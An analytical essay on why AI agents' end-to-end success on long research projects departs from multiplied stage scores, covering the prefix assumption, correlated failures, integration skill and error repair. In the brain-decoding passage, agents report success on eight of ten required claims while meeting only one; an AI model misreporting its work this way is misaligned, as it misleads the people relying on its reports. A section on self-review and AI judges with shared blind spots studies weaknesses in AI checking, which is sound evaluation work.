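Even a perfect estimate of k would describe what happens during a task only if the first part of a long task is as hard as it would be on its own, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. If an eight-hour coding task comes with a larger program to read, its first hour may already be harder than a one-hour task. METR's data normally can't be used to detect this, because each task has only one length and the score records only whether the agent finished. As long as success falls with length, a single survival curve can always be drawn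 through the results, whatever happened in the early steps.

Testing the assumption requires a task that can be lengthened without changing its beginning, and a record of whether the agent is still correct partway through. Zhao used a chain of simple sums. The model gets a starting number x₀ and two lists of coefficients, a and b, and has to report every value of

$$x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$$

A 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task, so the two share their first 24 correct answers. All the values are single digits. Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight runs per problem at each length. Zhao wrote down the main tests in advance but did not register them with an outside registry. The table shows how much accuracy on the shared steps fell when the task was twice as long.

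| Experiment, November 2026 | Model | Steps | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 |
| Replication, two sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 |
| Separation of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 |

The prefix assumption failed in all four experiments. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right in the short task, but 573 of 800 did in the long one.

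To find the cause, Zhao also gave the model the long lists but asked for only the first half of the values. For Qwen3-8B, lengthening the lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, while asking for more steps lowered it by 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Telling the model to stop halfway seemed, if anything, to raise accuracy by 3.3 points, which brings the total drop to 9.5 points. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text) to the prompt, a tiny amount for a modern model.

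For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 of the 31.5 points, or about half. Asking for more steps accounted for another 11.4, some of which may come from runs that gave no readable answer. The design can't show whether longer lists hurt performance because the right entry is harder to find or because the model writes a longer chain of reasoning.

The runs also failed much more often in their second half. An agent that gets 87% of 24-step tasks right should complete at least 76% of 48-step tasks if its chance of failing at each step stays constant within each problem. Zhao's figures for the pilot imply that at most about 22% of the runs completed all 48 steps. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the second half as a new task, its error rate fell back to roughly what it was on a short task.

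At least for these sums, pⁿ with a p measured on short tasks greatly overestimates success on long ones. The experiments used two fairly small open models and an artificial task with no tools, so we can't use the size of the effect to predict how a leading research agent would perform.

### Errors in the agent's own history

Sinha and colleagues found another way for p to fall during a task. To measure execution alone, they gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, it looked up the numbers for a new set of words and added them to a running total. Larger models did this correctly for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

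Accuracy fell partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because it contained errors. The researchers edited the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on a later turn. Models made more mistakes when their history contained more mistakes, and using larger models didn't remove the effect. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

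This means one error can do damage even if the next step doesn't use the wrong result. In pⁿ the first error ends the project, so its effect on later steps doesn't matter, but under partial credit the error lowers the score for everything that follows. Both of Zhao's models reason before answering and still got worse on longer tasks, so reasoning evidently doesn't fix every effect of length.

### From software tasks to research projects

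The fly-neuroscience study gives some reason to expect the prefix assumption to fail in research. Its agents did worse on several stages in full runs than when they did those stages as separate tasks, even where the score didn't depend on their earlier output.

METR's actual numbers are harder to apply to research, because its original tasks are much tidier. They are self-contained, and a program can score the results. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. They found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but that agents' scores on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates. METR also expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

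The November 2026 update included some tasks closer to research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a time horizon of a working week can therefore fail at a research task for reasons that have little to do with the task's length.

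*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use on their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The extrapolations convert scores on a separate index of AI capability into METR horizons, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. But even a gap a few times smaller would matter to anyone using the METR trend to predict when research will be automated.

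Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how difficulty for AI relates to human time, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

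The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

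The larger difficulty is that risk in a research project isn't spread evenly over the hours. In the duplicate-review study, deciding whether to include the control with randomly deleted reviews might take ten minutes, while cleaning the data and managing the fifteen runs might take a week. If the agent misses the control, a three-run version of the project fails just as the full version does. Halving the project's length would then not raise the success rate, whereas under a constant hazard rate it would rise to its square root.

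A research benchmark could measure this by giving an agent a short and a long version of the same project, for example one without the analysis and paper and one with them, and checking the plan and data at the same point in both. If the plan is worse in the longer version, stagewise scores overstate what the agent can do in a full project. Restarting the agent from a verified halfway point, as Zhao did with the sums, would show how much of the loss is recoverable.

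## When failures in different components are not independent

The chance of getting both the plan and the code right always equals the chance of a sound plan times the chance of correct code in the runs where the plan is sound. The multiplicative rule instead uses the chance of correct code over all runs. These two chances of correct code are equal only if the plan and the code are independent, meaning that a sound plan makes correct code no more or less likely.

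Multiplying stagewise scores still relies on the assumption that failures in different components are independent. In a stagewise test of coding, the agent receives a sound plan for every project, including those it couldn't have planned itself. If those projects are also harder to code, the agent's coding score is lower than its success rate on the projects it can plan, and the product of its planning and coding scores underestimates its end-to-end success rate.

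### The range of possible success rates

If we know only the pass rates $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of the n components, the chance that all of them succeed must satisfy

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i - n + 1\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all succeed}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

The upper limit holds because a run succeeds only if every component does, including the weakest. The lower limit applies when failures overlap as little as possible. Component i fails in a share 1 − pᵢ of runs, and if no two components fail in the same run, the total share of failed runs is the sum of these shares. The table gives the limits for six components with equal pass rates.

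| Pass rate of each component | Least overlap | Independent failures | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The last column uses the weakest-link rule, which is exactly right when the other components fail only in runs where the weakest one also fails. For the uneven agent with a planning score of 0.40, every coding, analysis and writing failure would have to occur in the 60% of runs with a bad plan.

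When every component is very reliable, the product of their success rates is close to the lowest possible end-to-end success rate, so dependence between failures can hardly reduce it further. If each component has a success rate of 0.80, dependence could make the end-to-end rate much higher or much lower than the product.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, multiplies checkpoint pass rates to explain why agents complete almost none of its tasks, which typically have 10 to 20 checkpoints. It calls this result "a mathematical inevitability", which is true only if the checkpoints are independent. If twelve checkpoints each have a pass rate of 0.7, the completion rate can be anywhere from 0 to 0.7.

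### Hard projects are hard in several ways

Failures probably overlap most often because some projects are harder than others. Suppose that half of an agent's projects are easy and half are hard, and that planning and coding fail independently within each half.

| Projects | Planning | Coding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Hard half | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

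The product of the two overall scores is 0.49, but the agent gets both right in 55% of projects. The difference is the covariance between the two pass rates across projects, here 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. This difference matters more with more components. With six components like these, the agent would complete 37% of projects, while multiplying the scores gives 12%. The mixture of easy and hard tasks behind the time-horizon curves works the same way.

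The covariance can also be negative. If half the projects were hard to plan but easy to code and the other half were the reverse, both scores would still be 0.70, but the agent would get both right only 43% of the time. A fixed time limit can have a similar effect, because an agent that spends longer getting its code to work has less time for the analysis.

In *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI personal assistants, failures clustered strongly on particular tasks. Six systems were run three times each, and 64.8% of the failures were on targets that the same system failed in all three runs. That share would have been about 37% if every target had been equally hard for every system, given that the systems failed about 61% of attempts overall. But difficulty depended heavily on the system. Among the five systems that used the same software, there were 425 cases of one system failing a target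 in all three runs, and in 305 of them another system completed the target at least once. An average difficulty rating for each project would therefore miss much of the clustering.

Research requests provide weaker evidence of the same effect. On ARE-bench, GPT-6.1-Sol's pass rate was about ten percentage points higher than the product of its stage scores. Difficulty shared across stages would produce a gap in this direction. The calculation would also produce one, because it treats every request as having the average number of stages, when short requests raise the pass rate more than long ones lower it.

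### AstaBench's near-zero completion rates

Bragg and colleagues explain their results on whole research projects by assuming that steps fail independently. If an agent has a 70% chance of completing each of about ten steps, its chance of completing the whole project is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. In 2025 they tested agents on two sets of 40 projects, one simplified and one harder. Asta Panda, running on Claude Sonnet 4, completed 70.5% of the steps in the simplified set but none of the projects. Asta CodeScientist, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 65.3% of the steps and two projects (5%), the highest project completion rate for any agent on either set. In the harder set, each agent completed one project.

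The prediction is about the right size, but getting close is easy when the answer is one or two projects out of 40. The prediction also changes a lot with the number of steps.

Li and colleagues provide a better test because their agent completed more tasks. In September 2026, they reported that Qiushi Engine, a research system running on a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro, met 416 of the 507 required items in the harder set (82.1%). The average task has 12.7 items, so if items were met independently, the system would complete about 8% of tasks. Using each task's own number of items raises the prediction slightly, to 3.5 of the 40 tasks, compared with the four that Qiushi Engine completed.

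This result is consistent with the multiplicative rule but is weak evidence for it, because the exact 95% confidence interval for four out of 40 is 2.8% to 23.7%. The true completion rate could be anywhere from a third of the prediction to nearly three times the prediction. The result still rules out a rate near 82%, which full overlap would give if all the items were equally hard.

Even with a larger sample, a match would be weak evidence for independence. The items are requirements on a checklist, so an agent can miss one and still meet those after it. Difficulty also varies both between items and between tasks, and these two kinds of variation have opposite effects. The next table shows three ways to average 70% on ten items when failures within each task are independent.

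| How difficulty varies | Tasks with all ten items met |
|---|---|
| Every item has a pass rate of 0.70 | 2.8% |
| In every task, five items have 0.95 and five have 0.45 | 1.4% |
| Half the tasks have 0.95 on every item, half have 0.45 | 30% |

Real benchmarks have both kinds of variation, so the two errors can partly cancel. Qiushi Engine's misses were uneven across items. Li and colleagues found missing statistical tests or repeated runs in 16 of the 40 tasks, while the agent usually met the items for loading data and implementing the main method.

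The number of items missed in each task is more informative than the number of complete tasks. In Li and colleagues' data, the variance in misses per task is about 19% larger than expected if all 507 items were independent and equally hard. Chance alone would produce an excess of this size about one time in five, and most of the excess comes from two tasks with six misses each. There could be more clustering than this suggests, because differences between items within a task make the totals less variable. Still, the data show no sign of strong dependence across the whole benchmark.

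### One fault behind several failures

One of those two tasks was to extract medication details from clinical text using GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. Qiushi Engine couldn't get access to either model, so it lost the two items that required using them. It also lost the items for repeated runs, statistical testing, a meta-analysis and a comparison of model sizes.

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one underlying fault makes several components fail together. This is a particular concern in systems with backups. Redundant parts provide good protection if they wear out at random times, but may provide none if they share a design flaw. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because the same vibration damaged all three parts of a triply redundant system.

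The missing models lowered the completion rate less than six unrelated faults could have, because they spoiled only one project rather than up to six.

A simple model shows both effects. Suppose six components each succeed in 80% of runs. In a share c of runs, a shared fault makes all six fail. In the remaining runs they fail independently, just often enough to keep each pass rate at 0.80. The chance that all six succeed is then

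$$(1-c)\left(\frac{0.8}{1-c}\right)^{6}$$

Suppose two checkers each catch 80% of errors and share a blind spot containing a fraction c of all errors. The table compares the two cases.

| Shared fault or blind spot, c | All six components succeed | Both checkers miss an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

As c rises from 0 to 0.2, the end-to-end success rate increases from the product of the component success rates to the lowest of those rates. Over the same range, the share of the first checker's missed errors that the second checker catches falls from four-fifths to zero.

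### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At the time, engineers were using N-version programming in aircraft and railway signalling. In this method, several people write the same program without consulting each other, all the versions run on the same input, and the standard form uses the majority output. The method is most valuable if the versions rarely make the same mistake.

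Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared every output with a trusted reference program.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

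About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. The programmers also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may lead different people to the same mistake. Their experiment covered one fairly small program, and they conclude only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

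*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. It used five coding scaffolds, 23 models (including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these 48 programs failed, compared with 115 inputs expected if failures were independent. The main shared mistake, made by many programs, was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs from several scaffolds.

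Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures, so the improvement over a typical program is much smaller. The worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed a mistake only when no other program in the group shared it.

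This kind of overlap may be impossible to measure when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Research agents fail often enough to make the measurement practical, as long as evaluators publish which components failed in each run as well as the averages.

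### Language models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

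Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two models that are both wrong should agree more often than if they had chosen at random. But that can't easily explain why models from the same company made more similar mistakes, or why more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a weak second model with a stronger one may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the proportion of the remaining errors that both models share.

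*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much shared failures reduce the benefit of combining several programs. Twelve models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, solved 224 problems in five languages. A majority vote of five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking a model for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, which are also the cases where another program's answer would be most useful.

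These experiments compare different attempts at the same component, so they don't measure how often a bad plan and bad code occur in the same project. They apply more directly to an agent whose work another model checks.

### When the same model writes and reviews

Suppose an agent omits the control with randomly deleted reviews because it doesn't see the need for one. If the same model then checks the plan, it will probably overlook the omission for the same reason. A separate test might show that the model catches 80% of errors in other people's plans, but that score is weak evidence of how many of its own errors it would catch. A forecaster who wants to include self-review as a repair step needs a score measured on the agent's own mistakes.

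Shared mistakes also affect grading. Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. On the AstaBench leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges whole projects and is also the model behind one of the ranked agents. Nobody has shown that this distorts the ranking, and the judge sees a rubric and the agent's files, which should help it catch errors. But if the judge and the agent misunderstand a statistical test in the same way, the judge could accept a wrong result.

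When a developer combines several models, overlapping failures among the components that do the work are therefore an advantage if the individual pass rates stay the same. A checker with different blind spots from those components can be worth choosing even if its score is somewhat lower. The checker can also be a short program instead of a language model. For example, a program that searches for near-copies between the training and test reviews can find a leak even if every available model would miss it.

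## Is joining the steps together a skill of its own?

Overlap between failures can't explain every low end-to-end score. If an agent passes each of six stages 95% of the time, it should complete at least 70% of its projects, however the failures are arranged. If it completes only half, then either some stages go worse in a full run than in separate tests, or something goes wrong between them. Integration skill is the ability to avoid these losses. One way to measure it is as a ratio:

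$$I = \frac{\text{observed end-to-end success}}{\text{success predicted from component scores with correct inputs}}$$

If I is 1, the agent does exactly as well as its component scores predict. A value below 1 means that the agent loses some performance when it joins the steps together. A value above 1 could mean that the agent repairs its mistakes, or just that the prediction was too low.

The prediction depends on the combination rule. Suppose the uneven agent from earlier, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40, completes 30% of its projects, and a second agent, which scores 0.80 on all five components, completes 36%.

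| Combination rule | I, uneven agent | I, even agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Weakest link | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Product | 1.15 | 1.10 |

Under the additive rule, both agents are very poor at joining steps, and the even one is slightly better. Under the multiplicative rule, both do better than the rule predicts, and the uneven one is ahead. Saying that an agent lacks integration skill therefore makes no sense without naming the rule.

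In the brain-decoding project, Jiang and colleagues calculate the overall score as a weighted average of the stage scores, so the stagewise score is itself the additive prediction. The measured value of I is 0.68 for Codex with GPT-5.5, 0.77 for Claude Code with Opus 4.8, and 0.83 for Kimi Code with K3. These ratios probably overstate the loss, because the correct inputs also showed the agents what the judges were looking for.

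The three rules agree when there are only a few components and every score is close to 1. The cleanest experiments therefore use only tasks a model can already do.

### What joining the steps involves

An agent has to hand over each result in a form the next stage can use. The unusable model files from the fly study's full runs are one example of this failing. AutoResearchClaw, a system with its own research workflow, scored 65.6 out of 100 for method design on the brain-decoding project, compared with 60.9 for plain Codex with the same model. It then failed at the same point in both runs, once because of a missing software import and once because it misidentified a data set. It scored zero for analysis and writing.

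Robots provide a clearer example of a bad handover. According to *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026), robot skills that work from clean starting positions become unreliable when chained together. One skill may leave the gripper shifted, the object displaced or the camera at an odd angle, and the next skill then stalls.

Decisions also have to stay consistent across stages. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) discusses this using the example of a search for lung-cancer biomarkers. The clinical endpoint should determine the statistical model, and the analysis of mechanisms should concern the biomarker claimed in the resulting paper. If the agent picks the wrong patients or endpoint, the error can spread to every later analysis, and extra analyses may only make the report look more complete.

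Agents find it hard to keep to the original goal. In the first brain-decoding run, one Codex agent used a set of research skills called ARIS and another used a set called Orchestra. Within half an hour of starting the experiments, each reported success on eight of the ten required claims, but had met only one. Both agents still had the list of claims but had stopped applying the accompanying criteria.

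Dividing effort requires some sense of how long things take. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, agents mistook total processor time for elapsed time on four occasions and stopped training because they thought it had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it had. Another agent stopped a training run after three passes over the data because it had "plateaued", then let a different method continue even though that method's early results were worse.

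Finally, the agent has to choose the next step. Agents in the same study had no ready-made measure of success for body tracking, and in six of the eight attempts with more than one version, the final submission was worse than an earlier version. In four of those, it was worse than the first version. For locating body points, where agents had labelled data and a clear metric, every attempt with more than one version improved on its first. Body tracking is a single stage, though, so this failure may come from poor judgement of results and have little to do with joining stages.

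### Knowing both halves of an answer

Press and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3 models often failed a two-part factual question even when they could answer both parts separately. They called this the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) defines it as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, among those where it gets both parts right. For example, a model may know that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971, but fail to say when the book's author was born.

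The gap doesn't depend on the combination rule, because it is measured only on items where both parts succeed. All three rules predict a combined score of 1 on those items, so I is 1 minus the gap.

| Model | Gap | I |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 0.51 |
| o4-mini | 18% | 0.82 |

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured these gaps on four tasks with 100 examples each, using models that are now old. Larger models had smaller gaps, but the gap did not shrink between the Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The drop in the gap from GPT-4o to o4-mini suggests that reasoning before answering helps a lot, since the model can write down the author's name and then look up the year. But o4-mini may differ from GPT-4o in other ways, and DeepSeek's reasoning model reduced the gap only from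 41% to 31%.

In a wider test of a small Llama 3 model on 18 tasks, the share of items where the model got both parts right did not correlate with the share where it also got the combined answer right. Component scores therefore did not help predict which combinations the model could manage.

A correct answer to a two-step question doesn't always show that the model joined the steps. When Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside the models, they could often detect the intermediate answer, such as an English antonym that the model then translated into Spanish. But when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, they found almost no sign of the director, and the model seemed to go straight from the film to the year. Failing such a question may therefore mean that the model never learned the shortcut, not that it is bad at joining steps in general.

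### Several tasks at once

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, removed the need to pass anything from one task to the next by putting several independent questions into one prompt. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly three times out of three when each was asked alone. A question with a true success rate of 80% has about an even chance of passing that filter, so they measured single-question accuracy again in separate runs.

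Accuracy still fell on most question sets, by more than the single-question error rates predicted. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when it answered ten graduate-level science questions together. Two sets of factual questions that need little reasoning showed no such loss.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to an implicit reasoning budget. In the open models, the amount of reasoning per question shrank roughly in proportion to a power of the number of questions k:

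$$\frac{T(k)}{T(1)} \approx k^{m}$$

Here T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens a question gets in a group of k. The median m was −0.54, so a question in a group of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Easy and hard questions lose about the same fraction, but only the hard ones are left with less than they need. Performance fell on the same kinds of questions when the researchers cut the reasoning short.

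The budget explanation fits the results for independent tasks, but it may not be enough for research, where steps depend on each other. In Zhao's experiments, doubling the task reduced output per step from 54 to 48 tokens on independent sums, as the explanation predicts. On chained sums, output per step rose from 144 to 195 tokens, but accuracy on the shared steps still fell.

In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models much larger groups of up to 2,000 simple items, such as film reviews, and asked for an exact total, such as the number of favourable reviews. Every model had handled every item correctly when given that item alone. Success declined slowly up to roughly 20 to 100 items and then collapsed. At 1,000 items or more, no model succeeded more than 40% of the time.

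The collapse is weaker evidence of an integration problem than it looks. An exact total usually requires every item to be right, and a model that is 99.9% accurate on each of 1,000 items gets them all right only 37% of the time. Runs in which a model classified every item correctly and still gave the wrong total are stronger evidence, because the error can only have come from combining the classifications into a total.

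Chen and colleagues also found that success correlated more strongly with the number of items (−0.61) than with the length of the prompt (−0.37). With the number of items fixed, the correlation with length was close to zero, and padding each item to more than twice its length made little difference. At least for these tasks, handling many items is harder than reading a long prompt.

### The case for a distinct ability

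If joining steps together is a separate skill, models with similar component scores should sometimes perform differently on the whole task. Li and colleagues tested two open models that fit this pattern. The models have the same size and architecture but were trained differently. The table shows their accuracy, in percent, on ordinary samples of questions answered one at a time and in groups of six.

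| Question set | R1 Qwen3 8B, single | R1 Qwen3 8B, six | Qwen3 8B, single | Qwen3 8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 60.8 | 48.1 | 58.7 | 53.4 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.8 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 81.6 | 64.5 | 87.2 | 84.0 |

The R1 model scores slightly higher than the other model on single science and mathematics questions but lower on groups of six. A developer who chose between the two models by their single-question scores would pick the worse one for grouped questions.

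Training experiments give another reason to treat joining steps as a separate skill. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a small model either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of operations. Training on single operations improved those operations but hardly helped with sequences, whereas training on sequences improved both. The difference was largest when the model had to combine results from separate branches. On these tasks, every version was nearly perfect on single operations, but the accuracy of the version trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the full task got longer.

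Practice at joining steps can also help with longer combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 58.5% to 78.4%.

### The case against

The loss may come from an ordinary component skill that nobody tested on the right inputs. He and colleagues prove that a model's failure rate on a sequence is at most Cε, where ε is its error rate on single operations and C depends on how well the single-operation test covers the situations in the sequence. For a 30-step task, C is 30 if the test has the same mix of situations as the task, so an error rate of 0.5% allows at most 15% failures. If one situation is five times as common in the task as in the test, C can reach 150 and the limit rises to 75%. The model could then fail most sequences because it is bad at a kind of step that the test rarely included,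 without any separate weakness at joining steps.

Component scores can also predict performance on longer tasks quite well. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) used short test items that need no agent to predict 14 models' scores on four agent benchmarks, three of them in software engineering, with an average error under 4 points and a rank correlation above 0.80. This shouldn't work if models differ greatly in an ability that short items don't measure, but it would work if models that are good at the parts are usually good at joining them too. However, *PACE* selected the most predictive items from a large pool. *APTBench* (2025), which used whole benchmarks, found mostly weak, negative correlations between general scores and agent scores.

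A simple context limit is a poor explanation, since most responses in Li and colleagues' experiments used less than a quarter of the available context. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also found that, across ten models, scores on standard long-context tests were only weakly related to agent performance.

Reduced effort is more plausible, but it isn't really a rival explanation if integration skill includes dividing effort sensibly. The disagreement is then about whether the model itself has to change. If an agent does well once each hard step gets a fresh context and enough reasoning, a scaffold can fix the problem.

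Joining steps together also seems to be a collection of related abilities rather than one general ability. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to build a target number from a list of numbers. The models learned to handle arrangements of steps they hadn't seen, but some arrangements remained hard even with the same depth of nesting. The sequence training by He and colleagues helped only modestly on tasks that needed a new skill.

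### A test that could settle it

If integration skill is a general ability, a model that loses little on one pipeline should also lose little on an unrelated one. Researchers could measure I for many models on several pipelines and fit

$$\log I_{mp} = a_m + b_p + e_{mp}$$

Here $a_m$ is the part of the ratio that belongs to model m on every pipeline, $b_p$ is the loss that pipeline p causes for all models, and $e_{mp}$ is the remainder. If one model had ratios of 0.90 and 0.85 on fly behaviour and brain decoding, and another had 0.60 and 0.55, that would support a general ability. Ratios of 0.90 and 0.55 for one model and 0.60 and 0.85 for the other would point to problems specific to a model on a particular pipeline. The term $b_p$ also absorbs errors in the combination rule that affect all models equally. The pipelines can't be too hard, because $I$ is zero for every agent that never succeeds.

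The test also has to separate the possible causes. It would help to add an intermediate condition in which the agent starts each stage in a fresh workspace but with its own earlier outputs. Comparing this condition with a stagewise run would measure the damage from bad inputs, and comparing it with a continuous run would measure the effects of context and effort. The scaffold is another possible cause. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes an experiment that varies the model with the scaffold fixed, and then the scaffold with the model fixed.

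Nobody seems to have run this full test on research pipelines. The nearest evidence, from Li and colleagues, is mixed. The questions that a given model started getting wrong when they were grouped were largely the same across group sizes (a correlation of 0.81), but differed between models (0.24). In groups of six, the three models with R1 training lost more accuracy than the four other open models on all three question sets in the table above. This is some evidence of a stable difference between models, though it may only reflect how they handle batches of exam questions.

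For research projects, the only evidence comes from the two papers that Jiang and colleagues used. Claude Code and Kimi Code both gained at least twice as much from correct inputs in the first run on the forecasting project as on brain decoding. The loss clearly depended on the project, but two agents and two projects are far too few to show whether some models are consistently better at joining the steps.

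## How noticing and repairing errors changes the arithmetic

An agent that finds test reviews in its training data can remove them and repeat the fifteen training runs. The formula pⁿ leaves out such repairs because it counts every mistake as the end of the project.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability e, notices a mistake with probability d, and repairs a noticed mistake with probability r. A mistake then survives with probability 1 − dr, so the lasting error rate is e(1 − dr), and the chance of completing n steps is

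$$P(n) = \big(1 - e(1 - dr)\big)^n$$

The table applies this to an agent that makes a mistake in 2% of its steps.

| Share of mistakes repaired, dr | Lasting error rate | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 13% | 34 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.8 | 0.4% | 67% | 173 |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 90% | 693 |

An agent that notices a share d of its mistakes and repairs a share r of those can manage projects about 1/(1 − dr) times as long as it could without repair, so raising dr from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles that length. The agent needs to do both well. One that notices 95% of its mistakes but repairs only a tenth of those completes 16% of 100-step projects, barely more than one that notices nothing.

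The same correction applies to component scores. Six independent components with pass rates of 0.80 give a product of 0.26, but if the agent later repairs 80% of the failures, each rate becomes 0.96 and the product 0.78. The correction should include only repairs that the component tests left out. If the agent could debug its code during the coding test, the coding score already includes those repairs, and adding them would count them twice.

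### False alarms and late discovery

Checks sometimes flag correct work. Let f be the chance that a check flags a correct step, and h the chance that the agent then breaks the step while trying to fix it. The lasting error rate becomes

$$e(1 - dr) + (1 - e)fh$$

With e at 2% and dr at 0.8, the success rate over 100 steps is 67%. It falls to 41% if the check also flags 5% of correct steps and each false alarm has a 10% chance of damaging the step. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so on average this check raises about five false alarms per project and at most two real ones.

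A check that helps a weak agent can harm a strong one. If the agent's own error rate falls to 0.2% per step, it completes 82% of 100-step projects without the check and 58% with it.

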